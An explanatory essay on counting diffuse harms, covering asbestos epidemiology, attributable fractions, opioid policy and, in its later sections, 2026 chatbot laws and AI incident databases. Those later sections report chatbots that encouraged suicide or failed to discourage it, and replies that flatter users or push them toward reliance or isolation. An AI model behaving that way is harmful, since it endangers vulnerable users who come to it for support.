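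Forecasts require further assumptions. In 2014 a British government review projected that 10 million people a year could die of resistant infections by 2050. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, objected that nobody knew the current number well enough to project it decades ahead. Naghavi and colleagues now forecast 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050. The review's figure is roughly in line with the associated deaths but about five times the attributable ones. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the review also covered HIV and malaria.

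The 39 million deaths in Shetty's headline are the total attributable deaths that Naghavi and colleagues forecast for 2025 to 2050. Shetty writes "up to 39 million", but that is the central estimate in a range of 33 to 46 million. The forecast for associated deaths over the same period is 169 million.

### Asbestos and its signature disease

Deaths from resistant infections are hard to count partly because the patients die of pneumonia or sepsis, which treatable bacteria also cause. Asbestos is easier to identify as a cause because it produces mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen that is extremely rare among people who have never been exposed to asbestos. Mesothelioma is a *signature disease*, meaning it has so few other causes that a single case points to the exposure. A doctor who sees several cases among men in the same trade has good reason to suspect asbestos,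 even without statistics.

A case of lung cancer does not point to asbestos in the same way, because smoking and other causes produce so many cases. Working out how many lung cancers asbestos caused required knowing who had worked with it and how many of those people would have developed lung cancer anyway.

In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond used a trade union's membership records to find workers exposed to asbestos. The union's members installed insulation on buildings in and around New York. Their contact with asbestos was relatively light and intermittent, but any man on the membership rolls had almost certainly been exposed. The researchers listed the 632 members who had entered the trade before 1943, traced them through 1962, and established who had died and of what.

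They then compared these deaths with an expected number, which epidemiologists usually calculate from death rates in the general population. If a thousand men aged 60 normally have one lung cancer death a year, for instance, two hundred insulators aged 60 should have about 0.2 a year. Adding up these figures for every age and every year gives the number of deaths to expect if the trade added no risk.

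| Cause of death, 1943 to 1962 | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lungs) | 45 | 6.6 |
| Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum | 29 | 9.4 |
| All other cancers | 21 | 20.5 |

The bottom row makes the top one more convincing, because if the insulators had simply been an unhealthy group, or if their doctors had been unusually quick to diagnose cancer, the other cancers should also have been more common than expected. Smoking could explain part of the excess in lung cancer, since the comparison does not adjust for differences in smoking between insulators and other men, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

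Four of the 255 men who died had mesothelioma, a very high number for such a rare tumor. Another twelve died of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that asbestos causes. But the top row of the table shows about 38 excess deaths, and only three of those were from mesothelioma. Most of the people whom asbestos killed through cancer therefore seem to have died of ordinary kinds, and nobody could tell their tumors from the six or seven that would have occurred anyway. Mesothelioma helped to identify asbestos as the cause, but most of the deaths it caused could only be calculated statistically.

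(Some accounts give the result as 42 deaths against 6.02 expected. These figures come from a later paper, Selikoff's *Lung Cancer and Mesothelioma During Prospective Surveillance of 1249 Asbestos Insulation Workers*, and cover only lung cancer deaths at least twenty years after a man started work.)

Other studies found the same pattern. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that the British epidemiologist Richard Doll had earlier followed 113 men with at least twenty years of asbestos exposure and found 11 lung cancer deaths where 0.8 were expected. Between 1967 and 1979, Selikoff's team monitored 17,800 members of the insulators' union in the United States and Canada. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* reports 236 mesotheliomas among them by the age of 80, and roughly four times the normal rate of lung cancer. A sceptic might have attributed four mesotheliomas to chance,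 but it is very hard to explain 236 that way.

### The attributable fraction

Selikoff and colleagues measured the harm to one group of workers. To get from there to a toll for a whole country, an epidemiologist also needs to know how many people were exposed. The *attributable fraction* combines these. It is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. The usual formula, which dates from 1953, is

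p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the share of the population exposed and RR is the relative risk, in this case the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

If the risk among unexposed people is set at 1, the average risk in the whole population is (1 − p) + p × RR, which simplifies to 1 + p(RR − 1). Without the exposure, the average would be 1, so the exposure adds p(RR − 1). Dividing that by the average risk gives the formula for the share of cases that the exposure causes. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains that this is the same separation into expected and excess cases that Selikoff and colleagues made.

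Suppose half of a population is exposed to something that raises the risk of a disease by 10 percent, so p = 0.5 and RR = 1.1. The formula gives 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 of every 1,000 unexposed people fall ill, then 110 of every 1,000 exposed people do, and 10 of the 210 cases are due to the exposure.

A small increase in risk can cause many deaths. In one example in the table, an exposure that raises the risk of a disease by 10 percent causes about 4,760 of the 100,000 deaths from that disease each year. A much more dangerous exposure that reaches few people can have a similar toll. The table's other example affects only 1 percent of the population but multiplies the risk by 6.8, as asbestos apparently did for cancers of the lung or pleura among the New York insulators.

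| | Common exposure, small effect | Rare exposure, large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people exposed (p) | 50% | 1% |
| Relative risk (RR) | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Attributable fraction | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Deaths caused, out of 100,000 | about 4,760 | about 5,480 |
| Deaths caused if the true RR is 0.1 lower | 0 | about 5,390 |

The bottom row shows why diffuse harm is much harder to establish, even when as many people die. If researchers have overestimated the relative risk by 0.1, the toll of the rare exposure hardly changes, but the toll of the common one disappears. Errors of that size are easy to make, because the exposed half of the population might smoke slightly more than the other half, or be slightly older or poorer.

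Epidemiologists call this problem confounding. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* notes that the formula is guaranteed to be valid only if there is no confounding. Researchers usually adjust the relative risk for differences such as age and smoking, but putting an adjusted figure into this formula can still give the wrong answer. A safer version is q(RR − 1) / RR, where q is the share of *cases* who were exposed, rather than the share of the population. It works with a correctly adjusted relative risk, but researchers must find out which of the sick people were exposed. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines how large the error in the usual formula can be.

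The Asian hospital study gives some idea of how much adjusting for differences between patients can matter. About 74 percent of the infections were resistant, and the crude death rates imply a relative risk of about 1.26. With these numbers, the formula gives an attributable fraction of roughly 16 percent, compared with the study's adjusted figure of 19.8 percent.

### From a population to one person

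The attributable fraction describes a population, but a court usually has to decide whether an exposure harmed a particular person. For this, lawyers and epidemiologists often use the *probability of causation*, which they estimate as (RR − 1) / RR, the share of exposed cases in excess of the baseline. Guests who ate chicken at the wedding lunch were ten times as likely to fall ill as those who didn't, so the estimate for any one sick guest who ate it is 9/10, equivalent to the earlier odds of nine to one. For a New York insulator with cancer of the lung or pleura, it is 5.8/6.8, or about 85 percent.

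In many civil cases, the claimant has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm. When the relative risk is above 2, more than half of the exposed cases are excess cases, so the formula gives more than 50 percent. Courts therefore look for a relative risk of at least 2. Some insurers use a similar rule, and *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population* describes national schemes that accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubled the risk.

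This rule treats very similar exposures very differently. If the court relies on this evidence alone, every claimant loses when the relative risk is 1.9 and the exposure accounts for 47 percent of exposed cases, but every claimant wins when the relative risk is 2.1 and the share is 52 percent. The common exposure in the table causes some 4,760 deaths a year, but its probability of causation is only about 9 percent, so none of the families could prove a case on the statistics alone.

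The standard objection to the formula is that it misses people whom an exposure makes ill sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts count something as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. The formula counts only the extra people who fall ill, and the paper calls it a "common fallacy" to treat the result as a probability of causation.

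*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later in the study. B and B's twin survive. Half the exposed people and half the unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero. Yet the exposure certainly shortened A's life. If the study had ended between the two deaths, the only death would have been among the exposed, and the formula would have given 100 percent.

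Some experts therefore treat the result as a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, argues that a relative risk above 2 is enough to show that causation is more likely than not, unless something marks the claimant as atypical. A relative risk below 2 does not by itself show the opposite, since the true probability may still be above 50 percent. The condition about typical claimants matters because a relative risk is an average over everyone in a study, and the probability for a man who spent thirty years cutting asbestos may be very different from that for a man who spent one.

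The same objection applies to a national toll. Everyone dies eventually, so a death "caused" by an exposure is a death that came early, and a count of deaths does not show how early. To account for this, researchers use disability-adjusted life years, which add up the years of healthy life lost to early death and illness. The two measures can give very different results. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that deaths attributable to resistance will rise by about 70 percent between 2022 and 2050, but that healthy years lost will rise by only about 9 percent, because more of the people who die will be old.

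### What a calculated toll needs

Researchers can use all of these methods without naming the victims, but they need a fixed case definition, a stated alternative, a record of who was exposed, and enough time for the harm to appear. Researchers have made mistakes with each of these requirements.

Case definitions can change for reasons that have little to do with medicine. According to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, the number of lung cancers that Germany recognized as asbestos disease rose significantly once a certain level of past exposure was enough to qualify. A register that the accident insurers own and fund then began to require a minimum number of asbestos fibers in the lung tissue, and accepted cases leveled off at about 800 a year. The article is highly critical of the insurers, who save money when they recognize fewer cases, but its scientific objection seems strong.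 The most common type of asbestos does not last long in the lungs, so a worker it had harmed could easily have too few fibers to qualify.

Researchers often study resistant infections without comparing them with an alternative. De Kraker and Lipsitch cite a review of 286 studies on the burden of resistant infections, 89 of which had no comparison group. Such studies can show how many patients with resistant infections died, but not how many would have lived if their infections had been treatable or if they had never been infected. Only six of the 286 studies compared patients with resistant infections, treatable infections and no infection. All three groups are needed to calculate both attributable and associated deaths from the same data.

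For resistant infections, the equivalent of a union membership list is a laboratory test that shows whether a patient's bacteria were resistant. Shetty reports that only 131 of the 183 countries that answered the World Health Organization's 2026 survey could test for resistance in the selected bacteria. The rest couldn't do so even in their best-equipped laboratory. Researchers can fill such gaps with data from neighboring countries, but the Asian hospital results suggest that what holds in a rich country may not hold in a poorer one nearby.

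Time is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a study done too early can find little harm and seem reassuring. During the Second World War, the US Navy and the Maritime Commission had the pipe coverers in four shipyards examined for asbestosis. The doctors found three cases, all in men who had probably breathed more dust than the recommended limit, and concluded that the work was safe below that limit. But *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that the great majority of the workers had less than five years of exposure. Asbestosis usually takes much longer to develop.

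## Whether counting the dead brought action

The timing of government action on opioid deaths doesn't closely follow the research showing which drugs were responsible. This suggests that counting a harm and tracing it to a cause isn't enough to make governments act.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Some states and counties publish rising figures for opioid deaths, which mix legal and illegal drugs |
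| 2006 | Paulozzi and colleagues show that painkillers account for much of the national rise |
| 2009 | A federal brief shows that deaths involving opioid painkillers more than tripled in seven years |
| 2012–2013 | States begin to pass opioid laws much faster |
| 2017 | The federal government declares a public health emergency |

*Increase in Fatal Poisonings Involving Opioid Analgesics in the United States, 1999-2006* (Warner, Chen and Makuc, 2009), a seven-page brief, showed plainly that deaths involving opioid painkillers had risen from 4,041 in 1999 to 13,755 in 2006. Deaths involving methadone had risen nearly sevenfold. Officials reviewing the national health goals had already seen that poisoning deaths were moving away from the target, and they discussed "a lack of recognition of the extent of the problem" as one difficulty.

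Warner and colleagues name six federal agencies that were taking action in 2009, when 32 states already ran databases that tracked prescriptions for controlled drugs. But most state laws came later. In *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021) recorded when each state adopted six kinds of opioid policy, from limits on the length of a prescription to legal protection for people who give naloxone. Adoption picked up only after 2012 or 2013, and by early 2018 the average state had about four of the six. The national count therefore came six or seven years before the main wave of state laws, and eleven years before the emergency declaration.

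This is good evidence that a count is not enough to bring action before more people die. The count may still have led to action slowly, as officials came to believe it and drafted laws in response. But lawsuits and journalism could explain the timing equally well. An affiliate of the company that made OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug, states and cities later sued much of the industry, and reporters covered the deaths for years.

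News coverage also followed the death counts only partly. *Evaluation of Volume of News Reporting and Opioid-Related Deaths* (Hswen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared 35,758 online news reports about opioids from 2018 and 2019 with death rates in 464 counties. Counties with more deaths got more coverage. But at the same death rate, and after adjusting for income, education and several other differences, counties in the Northeast had about ten more reports per 100,000 people than counties in the Midwest, a large gap given that the typical county had only about nine. Rural counties got less coverage than urban ones, although their death rates were higher. The news reports all date from after the emergency declaration, so the study can't show what prompted it, but it suggests that politicians who learn about a problem from the news get a distorted version of the count.

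A better test of premise 1 would compare states. If recorded deaths drive legislation, states like Pennsylvania, where death certificates seldom named the drugs, should have passed opioid laws later than states with similar overall death rates whose certificates named them more often. The dates that Lee and colleagues compiled could be used for this comparison.

The delay mattered because heroin and then illegal fentanyl were replacing painkillers, and deaths kept rising even though prescriptions had been falling since 2012. Lee and colleagues compared states that adopted a policy with similar states that had not, over up to three years. Deaths from methadone and from drugs like oxycodone fell where doctors had to check a patient's prescription record before prescribing opioids, but deaths from heroin and cocaine rose where states regulated pain clinics. The researchers suggest that some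 people who lost access to painkillers switched to more dangerous drugs.

That explanation is plausible, but deaths also rose after states made naloxone easier to get, and an antidote seems unlikely to have caused most of that increase. States may have passed these laws as fentanyl was arriving. Matching is meant to account for this, but if it failed for naloxone, it may have failed for pain clinics too.

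### Named victims and large numbers

One explanation for the slow response is that people care less about numbers than about individuals. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives from statistical ones in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, and expected many strangers to send money. He expected few people to shed a tear or donate if they read instead that hospitals would get worse without a new sales tax and that slightly more patients would die as a result.

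Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) later tested this idea with real money in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and short description of one girl. Half the participants, chosen at random, first read a brief lesson explaining that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

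| Average donation | Statistics | One girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. If this result is right, campaigners can't make a death toll more persuasive by telling people they ought to care about it.

Other research suggests that sympathy weakens as the number of victims grows. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The total sum needed was the same in both cases, according to *Compassion Fade*. People reported more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group, even when they could identify the children in the group.

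Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes of the effect and concluded that proportion matters most. A named victim is the only member of a group of one, so saving her saves everybody. Small and colleagues write that ten deaths in a community of 200 would cause great alarm, while ten deaths among many millions would seem insignificant. This makes it harder to draw attention to diffuse harm. Even US overdose deaths amount to only about one person in 5,000 each year.

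But these experiments have not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of repeated studies, lists one attempt to replicate the donation experiment, which failed with an estimated effect of zero. When other researchers repeated the comparison between one child and eight with 1,835 Americans, they found no difference in how much people said they would give. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals showing one victim and those showing many. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a very weak effect (a correlation of 0.05). The three largest studies showed almost none.

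Real cases can look like stronger evidence than they are. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* describes how daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold in September 2015, after newspapers around the world printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who had drowned on the way to Greece. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May drew much less attention. But people remember the Kurdi photographs because they had such an effect, and many pictures of other dead children changed nothing. The later drownings also came after months of similar news.

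Human indifference to statistics is therefore unproven, and it would be a mistake to blame it for the slow response to opioids. The experiments are also a poor model of politics, since they measure how strangers spend $5. A named victim may matter to a legislature because her parents can testify, give interviews and sue, which nobody does for a statistical death.

### Indicators, events and blame

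In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how problems get a government's attention. He distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think somebody should do something about. A condition can become a problem when officials notice a change in an *indicator*, a routinely collected figure such as the number of road deaths. It can also become one after a *focusing event*, such as a disaster or an official's own experience. Kingdon thought that a focusing event seldom has this effect alone and more often strengthens a concern people already have.

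Even then, Kingdon argued, a law usually needs a workable proposal and a favorable political mood at the same time. This helps explain the opioid timeline. The indicator rose for years without a focusing event, and by 2017 the crisis had become an issue in a presidential election. Counting also has a smaller role in this theory than in premise 1, because an indicator is only one way to get attention and can't produce a law by itself.

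An indicator is still useful for slow harms because people can compare this year's figure with one from before they got used to the problem.

Deborah Stone's 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* puts more weight on blame. Stone argued that people demand action once they believe that human choices caused a harm, rather than nature or bad luck. Opposing sides therefore compete to have their own account of the cause accepted. Stone sorted these accounts into four kinds, which opioids can illustrate:

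- In an accidental story, nobody is responsible, and some people are just unlucky enough to become addicted.
- In an inadvertent story, doctors prescribe painkillers in good faith without foreseeing the result.
- In a mechanical story, somebody sets up a system that others carry out, such as a bonus scheme that rewards sales staff for selling higher doses.
- In an intentional story, a company knows about the danger and hides it.

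The death count was compatible with all four stories. Paulozzi and colleagues treated the harm as inadvertent, writing that prescriptions may have "inadvertently contributed" to the deaths, while the lawsuits treated it as intentional. But once heroin had its own code, the count made it much harder to blame the rise in deaths on heroin dealers and their customers.

Attributing deaths requires more in politics than in epidemiology, because a politician also needs someone to hold responsible. Epidemiologists can attribute many deaths to resistant infections, but it is hard to assign blame when millions of doctors, patients and farmers contributed, each with an ordinary reason to use antibiotics.

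Diffuse AI harms have no death toll, but a handful of companies make the most popular chatbots and decide how they behave. If Stone is right, legislators might act against those companies long before anyone counts the deaths.

### Chatbot laws and the missing evidence

States seem to have acted on chatbots in 2026. Virginia's legislature asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study two chatbot bills. JCOTS reports in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that legislators in 34 states had proposed about 100 such bills that year and that 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July, though elsewhere it gives 16 as the number of bills signed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, use a narrower definition and count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Nine of those laws take effect in 2027. The laws typically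 require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond in a set way when someone mentions suicide.

JCOTS found little evidence that chatbots cause emotional harm across a whole population. Most studies had small or unrepresentative samples and lasted only days or weeks. The products also change so often that a result from 2022 may not apply to a chatbot from 2024. JCOTS still recommended legislation, on the grounds that some users had suffered extreme harm and that companies had not done enough voluntarily.

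JCOTS drew part of its reasoning from social media, where researchers still disagree about the effect on mental health after years of study. It quotes Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have used how hard it is to get scientific answers to delay accountability. Nader made much the same complaint about toxic chemicals. JCOTS also cites evidence given to the British government that documented harm to individuals has historically been enough to force changes to unsafe products. For example, if a crib strangles a few infants, its maker can withdraw it without waiting for anyone to calculate a national death rate.

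If that is correct, premise 1 is too strong even as a claim about history. The comparison is imperfect because it is easy to see how a crib strangled a child, while a suicide usually has several causes and a chatbot may have been only one of them.

Legislators did have some numbers. JCOTS reports that 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, and that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with them. But the first figure measures exposure, and the second counts only the cases reporters happened to find. Neither has a comparison group or a baseline, so neither can show how many crises would have occurred without chatbots.

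California moved especially fast. In September 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law named for Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using the chatbot. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law requires time limits for minors and, in some cases, warnings to parents. The bill had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. *A Victory for Children*, a press release by Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the bill, quotes Raine's parents and says the law would help "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster".

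Grief was only one reason for the vote. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. Its sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped the measure after other advocates objected, but the new bill built on its framework, and OpenAI supported the final law. Legislators find it much easier to vote for a rule when the best-known company it covers does not object, though several industry groups opposed the bill as it stood in July.

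Acting without much evidence has drawbacks. The July version of California's bill set default limits of one hour for a single conversation and two hours a day. With so little research on cause and effect, these limits are a guess about how much use is safe.

New York has a similar difficulty with definitions. Its law, signed in October 2026, prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck points out that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. Researchers would need a case definition to draw the same line. New York passed its law without one, so the attorney general and the courts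 may have to decide where the line falls.

Some of these laws could also produce evidence, including counts of harm, that legislators did not have when they passed them. California's law requires independent audits and a system for reporting incidents, and JCOTS recommends similar duties in Virginia partly so that researchers can learn more.

### Australia's social media ban

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to ban social media accounts for children under 16, and since December 2025 the major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to enforce the ban. Supporters pointed to rising distress among teenagers, but more than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter arguing that a ban was too blunt an instrument.

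Health surveys and hospitals had recorded teenagers' mental health for years, so both sides in this dispute could cite counts of the outcome, but they disagreed about its cause. JCOTS cites a 2019 paper that examined more than 80 reviews and major studies of digital technology and adolescents. The paper found a small negative correlation between use and well-being, but most of the research was poor and measured people at only one point in time. Such studies can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on it. The government acted before anyone had settled the question.

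So far the ban has not changed behavior much. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a study that followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use was stable among children aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. It rose among those over 16, who are a rough comparison group because the ban does not apply to them. The ban may therefore have had a little more effect than the figures for younger teenagers suggest. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

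None of this shows whether the ban will improve mental health, which could take years to change. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that children may benefit from starting later, but that parents and schools may matter as much as restricting access. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have moved toward similar laws without waiting for the results.

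### Whether named children explain these laws

Someone who accepts premise 1 could reply that these are special cases. California's law is named after a boy whose parents campaigned for it, and bereaved parents also campaigned for the Australian ban. On this view, governments will act without a count when they can identify particular children who have been hurt, but they still need one for weakened judgment, which has no such victims.

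Legislators' choices give this some support, because they have mostly regulated chatbot harms with recognizable victims. In 2025 JCOTS drew attention to several concerns about chatbots, including their effects on work and on democratic culture. Since then, it says, public interest has focused mainly on health and well-being, and the new state laws overwhelmingly address emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusions.

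But children's suffering does not fully explain the new laws. JCOTS counts ten bills with specific provisions for minors that passed in other states, which suggests that several of the new laws had none. A White House executive order had also discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, so legislators who wanted to regulate chatbots had a good legal reason to write bills about minors.

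Lawmakers also don't always need the case of one particular child to act. On the day he signed the chatbot law, Newsom also signed one that bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling, to users under 16. The lawmakers who wrote it justified it by pointing to a mental health crisis among teenagers in general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definition was so broad that it would effectively ban social media for children under 16. The harm was fairly diffuse, with a whole age group as its victims, but most parents could recognize it in their own homes.

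Laws passed after a few terrible cases may also partly regulate slower, uncounted harms that share a cause with the more visible ones. California's chatbot law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against excessive flattery and against manipulative replies that encourage reliance or isolation. Such flattery and manipulation could affect many children who never come close to suicide.

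The reply is therefore partly right. A count seems unnecessary when the public can see who was hurt and which company to blame, or when most families recognize the harm. There are companies to blame for weakened judgment, but it is much harder to see who was hurt or for families to recognize the harm, especially in adults. A man who reasons a little less well than he did five years ago may not have noticed, and he is unlikely to testify about it before a legislature.

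## AI incidents and deaths linked to chatbots

Several organizations already count harm from AI. Two widely used records are the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit a case, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for its mostly wealthy member countries. Both rely mainly on news reports and list individual events, which works for a car crash or a death but much less well for a slow loss of judgment.

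### What counts as an incident

AIID's contributors send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and editors combine everything about the same event into one record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not investigate whether every allegation is true. If a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, that counts as near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acts on usually doesn't count.

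This case definition excludes most gradual harm. An editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough". Studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases go into a separate category called "issues". The AI Incident Database gives the example of a news story about the risks deepfakes pose to online relationships, which was not an incident because "we lack a specific example". If researchers proved that chatbots had weakened the reasoning of ten million people, editors following these rules would file the study as an issue, and the incident count would not change.

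OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident more broadly, as any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. A gradual decline in people's judgment might qualify as a circumstance. But the monitor finds its cases through a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the groups that describe harm from AI, or a plausible risk of it. An article can join a group only within four days of the event. A harm that builds up over ten years without a burst of news coverage is therefore very unlikely to enter the monitor, even if it meets the definition.

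Other organizations use different rules for counting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, so totals from different sources are hard to compare.

### What the records show

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents recorded in AIID grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention and that the news covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

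A rising count can also mean that more people are using AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these explanations for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which a US user sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the act or failed to discourage it.

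| Measure of these harmful conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated real number | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. AIID had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Only six of its twelve entries for 2025 described individual people, and three others reported safety tests that involved no users.

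For the bottom row, Mengesha and colleagues combined estimates of how many people use chatbots with OpenAI's figure for the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning. They estimate that all conversations of this kind, harmful or not, tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while the harmful share fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Chatbots therefore became safer per conversation, but the total harm grew. This result is fragile because the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave their conclusion a probability of only 59 percent.

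Companies add very little to these records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database. They could match 1,901 of them to reports the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after the incident. In these filings, companies must warn investors about important risks. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that kind of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular report. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves.

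The gap was widest for harm to society. The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only about 2 percent of the 169 incidents that involved disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem or concentrated power. Disclosure of these societal risks barely changed after ChatGPT's release, while disclosure of other risks improved. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when it may cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, but less reliable news harms nobody in particular. The study left out OpenAI, which did not file such reports, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's owner, Alphabet.

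Those 169 incidents show that damage to institutions can enter a database if it has a date. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. If readers gradually left the same sites over ten years because chatbots answered their questions, the damage might be just as great, but no editor would have an event to record.

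The records of harm to children are skewed in a similar way. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents, most of them from the OECD monitor. The most common harm to individual children was sexualization, with 316 incidents, including one in which students at a Spanish school made fake nude images of their classmates. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69. The researchers warn that these counts do not rank the harms by importance, because emotional dependence builds up in private and rarely produces anything to report. Their scheme also had a category for erosion of trust in public information, but they put none of the 1,331 incidents in it. Each incident could have only one label for its wider effects, so some may also have damaged trust, but the coders never judged that to be the main effect.

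Problems are recorded much more often when people have a routine way to report them. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) assembled 6,639 incident records to check a list of security risks. Public databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of them, and a database of harms and controversies supplied only 342. The project was about security, so these counts don't show how common security flaws are relative to harm to people. But engineers file technical reports on flaws, while harm to a person is usually recorded only if a journalist writes about it.

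### How deaths come to light

Deaths linked to chatbots are the closest thing to a death toll for AI. By November 2026, news reports and lawsuits had linked chatbots to at least sixteen suicides, starting with a Belgian man's in 2023. They had also linked chatbots to the deaths of at least four other users, from a fall, an overdose, a police shooting and an epileptic seizure.

The total depends heavily on which deaths count as linked to a chatbot. Several people who killed others, or are accused of it, had also consulted a chatbot, and including their victims would roughly double the number of deaths. Some had asked for practical information that they could have found elsewhere. Even for suicides, someone has to decide whether to count only cases where the chatbot encouraged the person, or also those where the person confided in it and did not get help.

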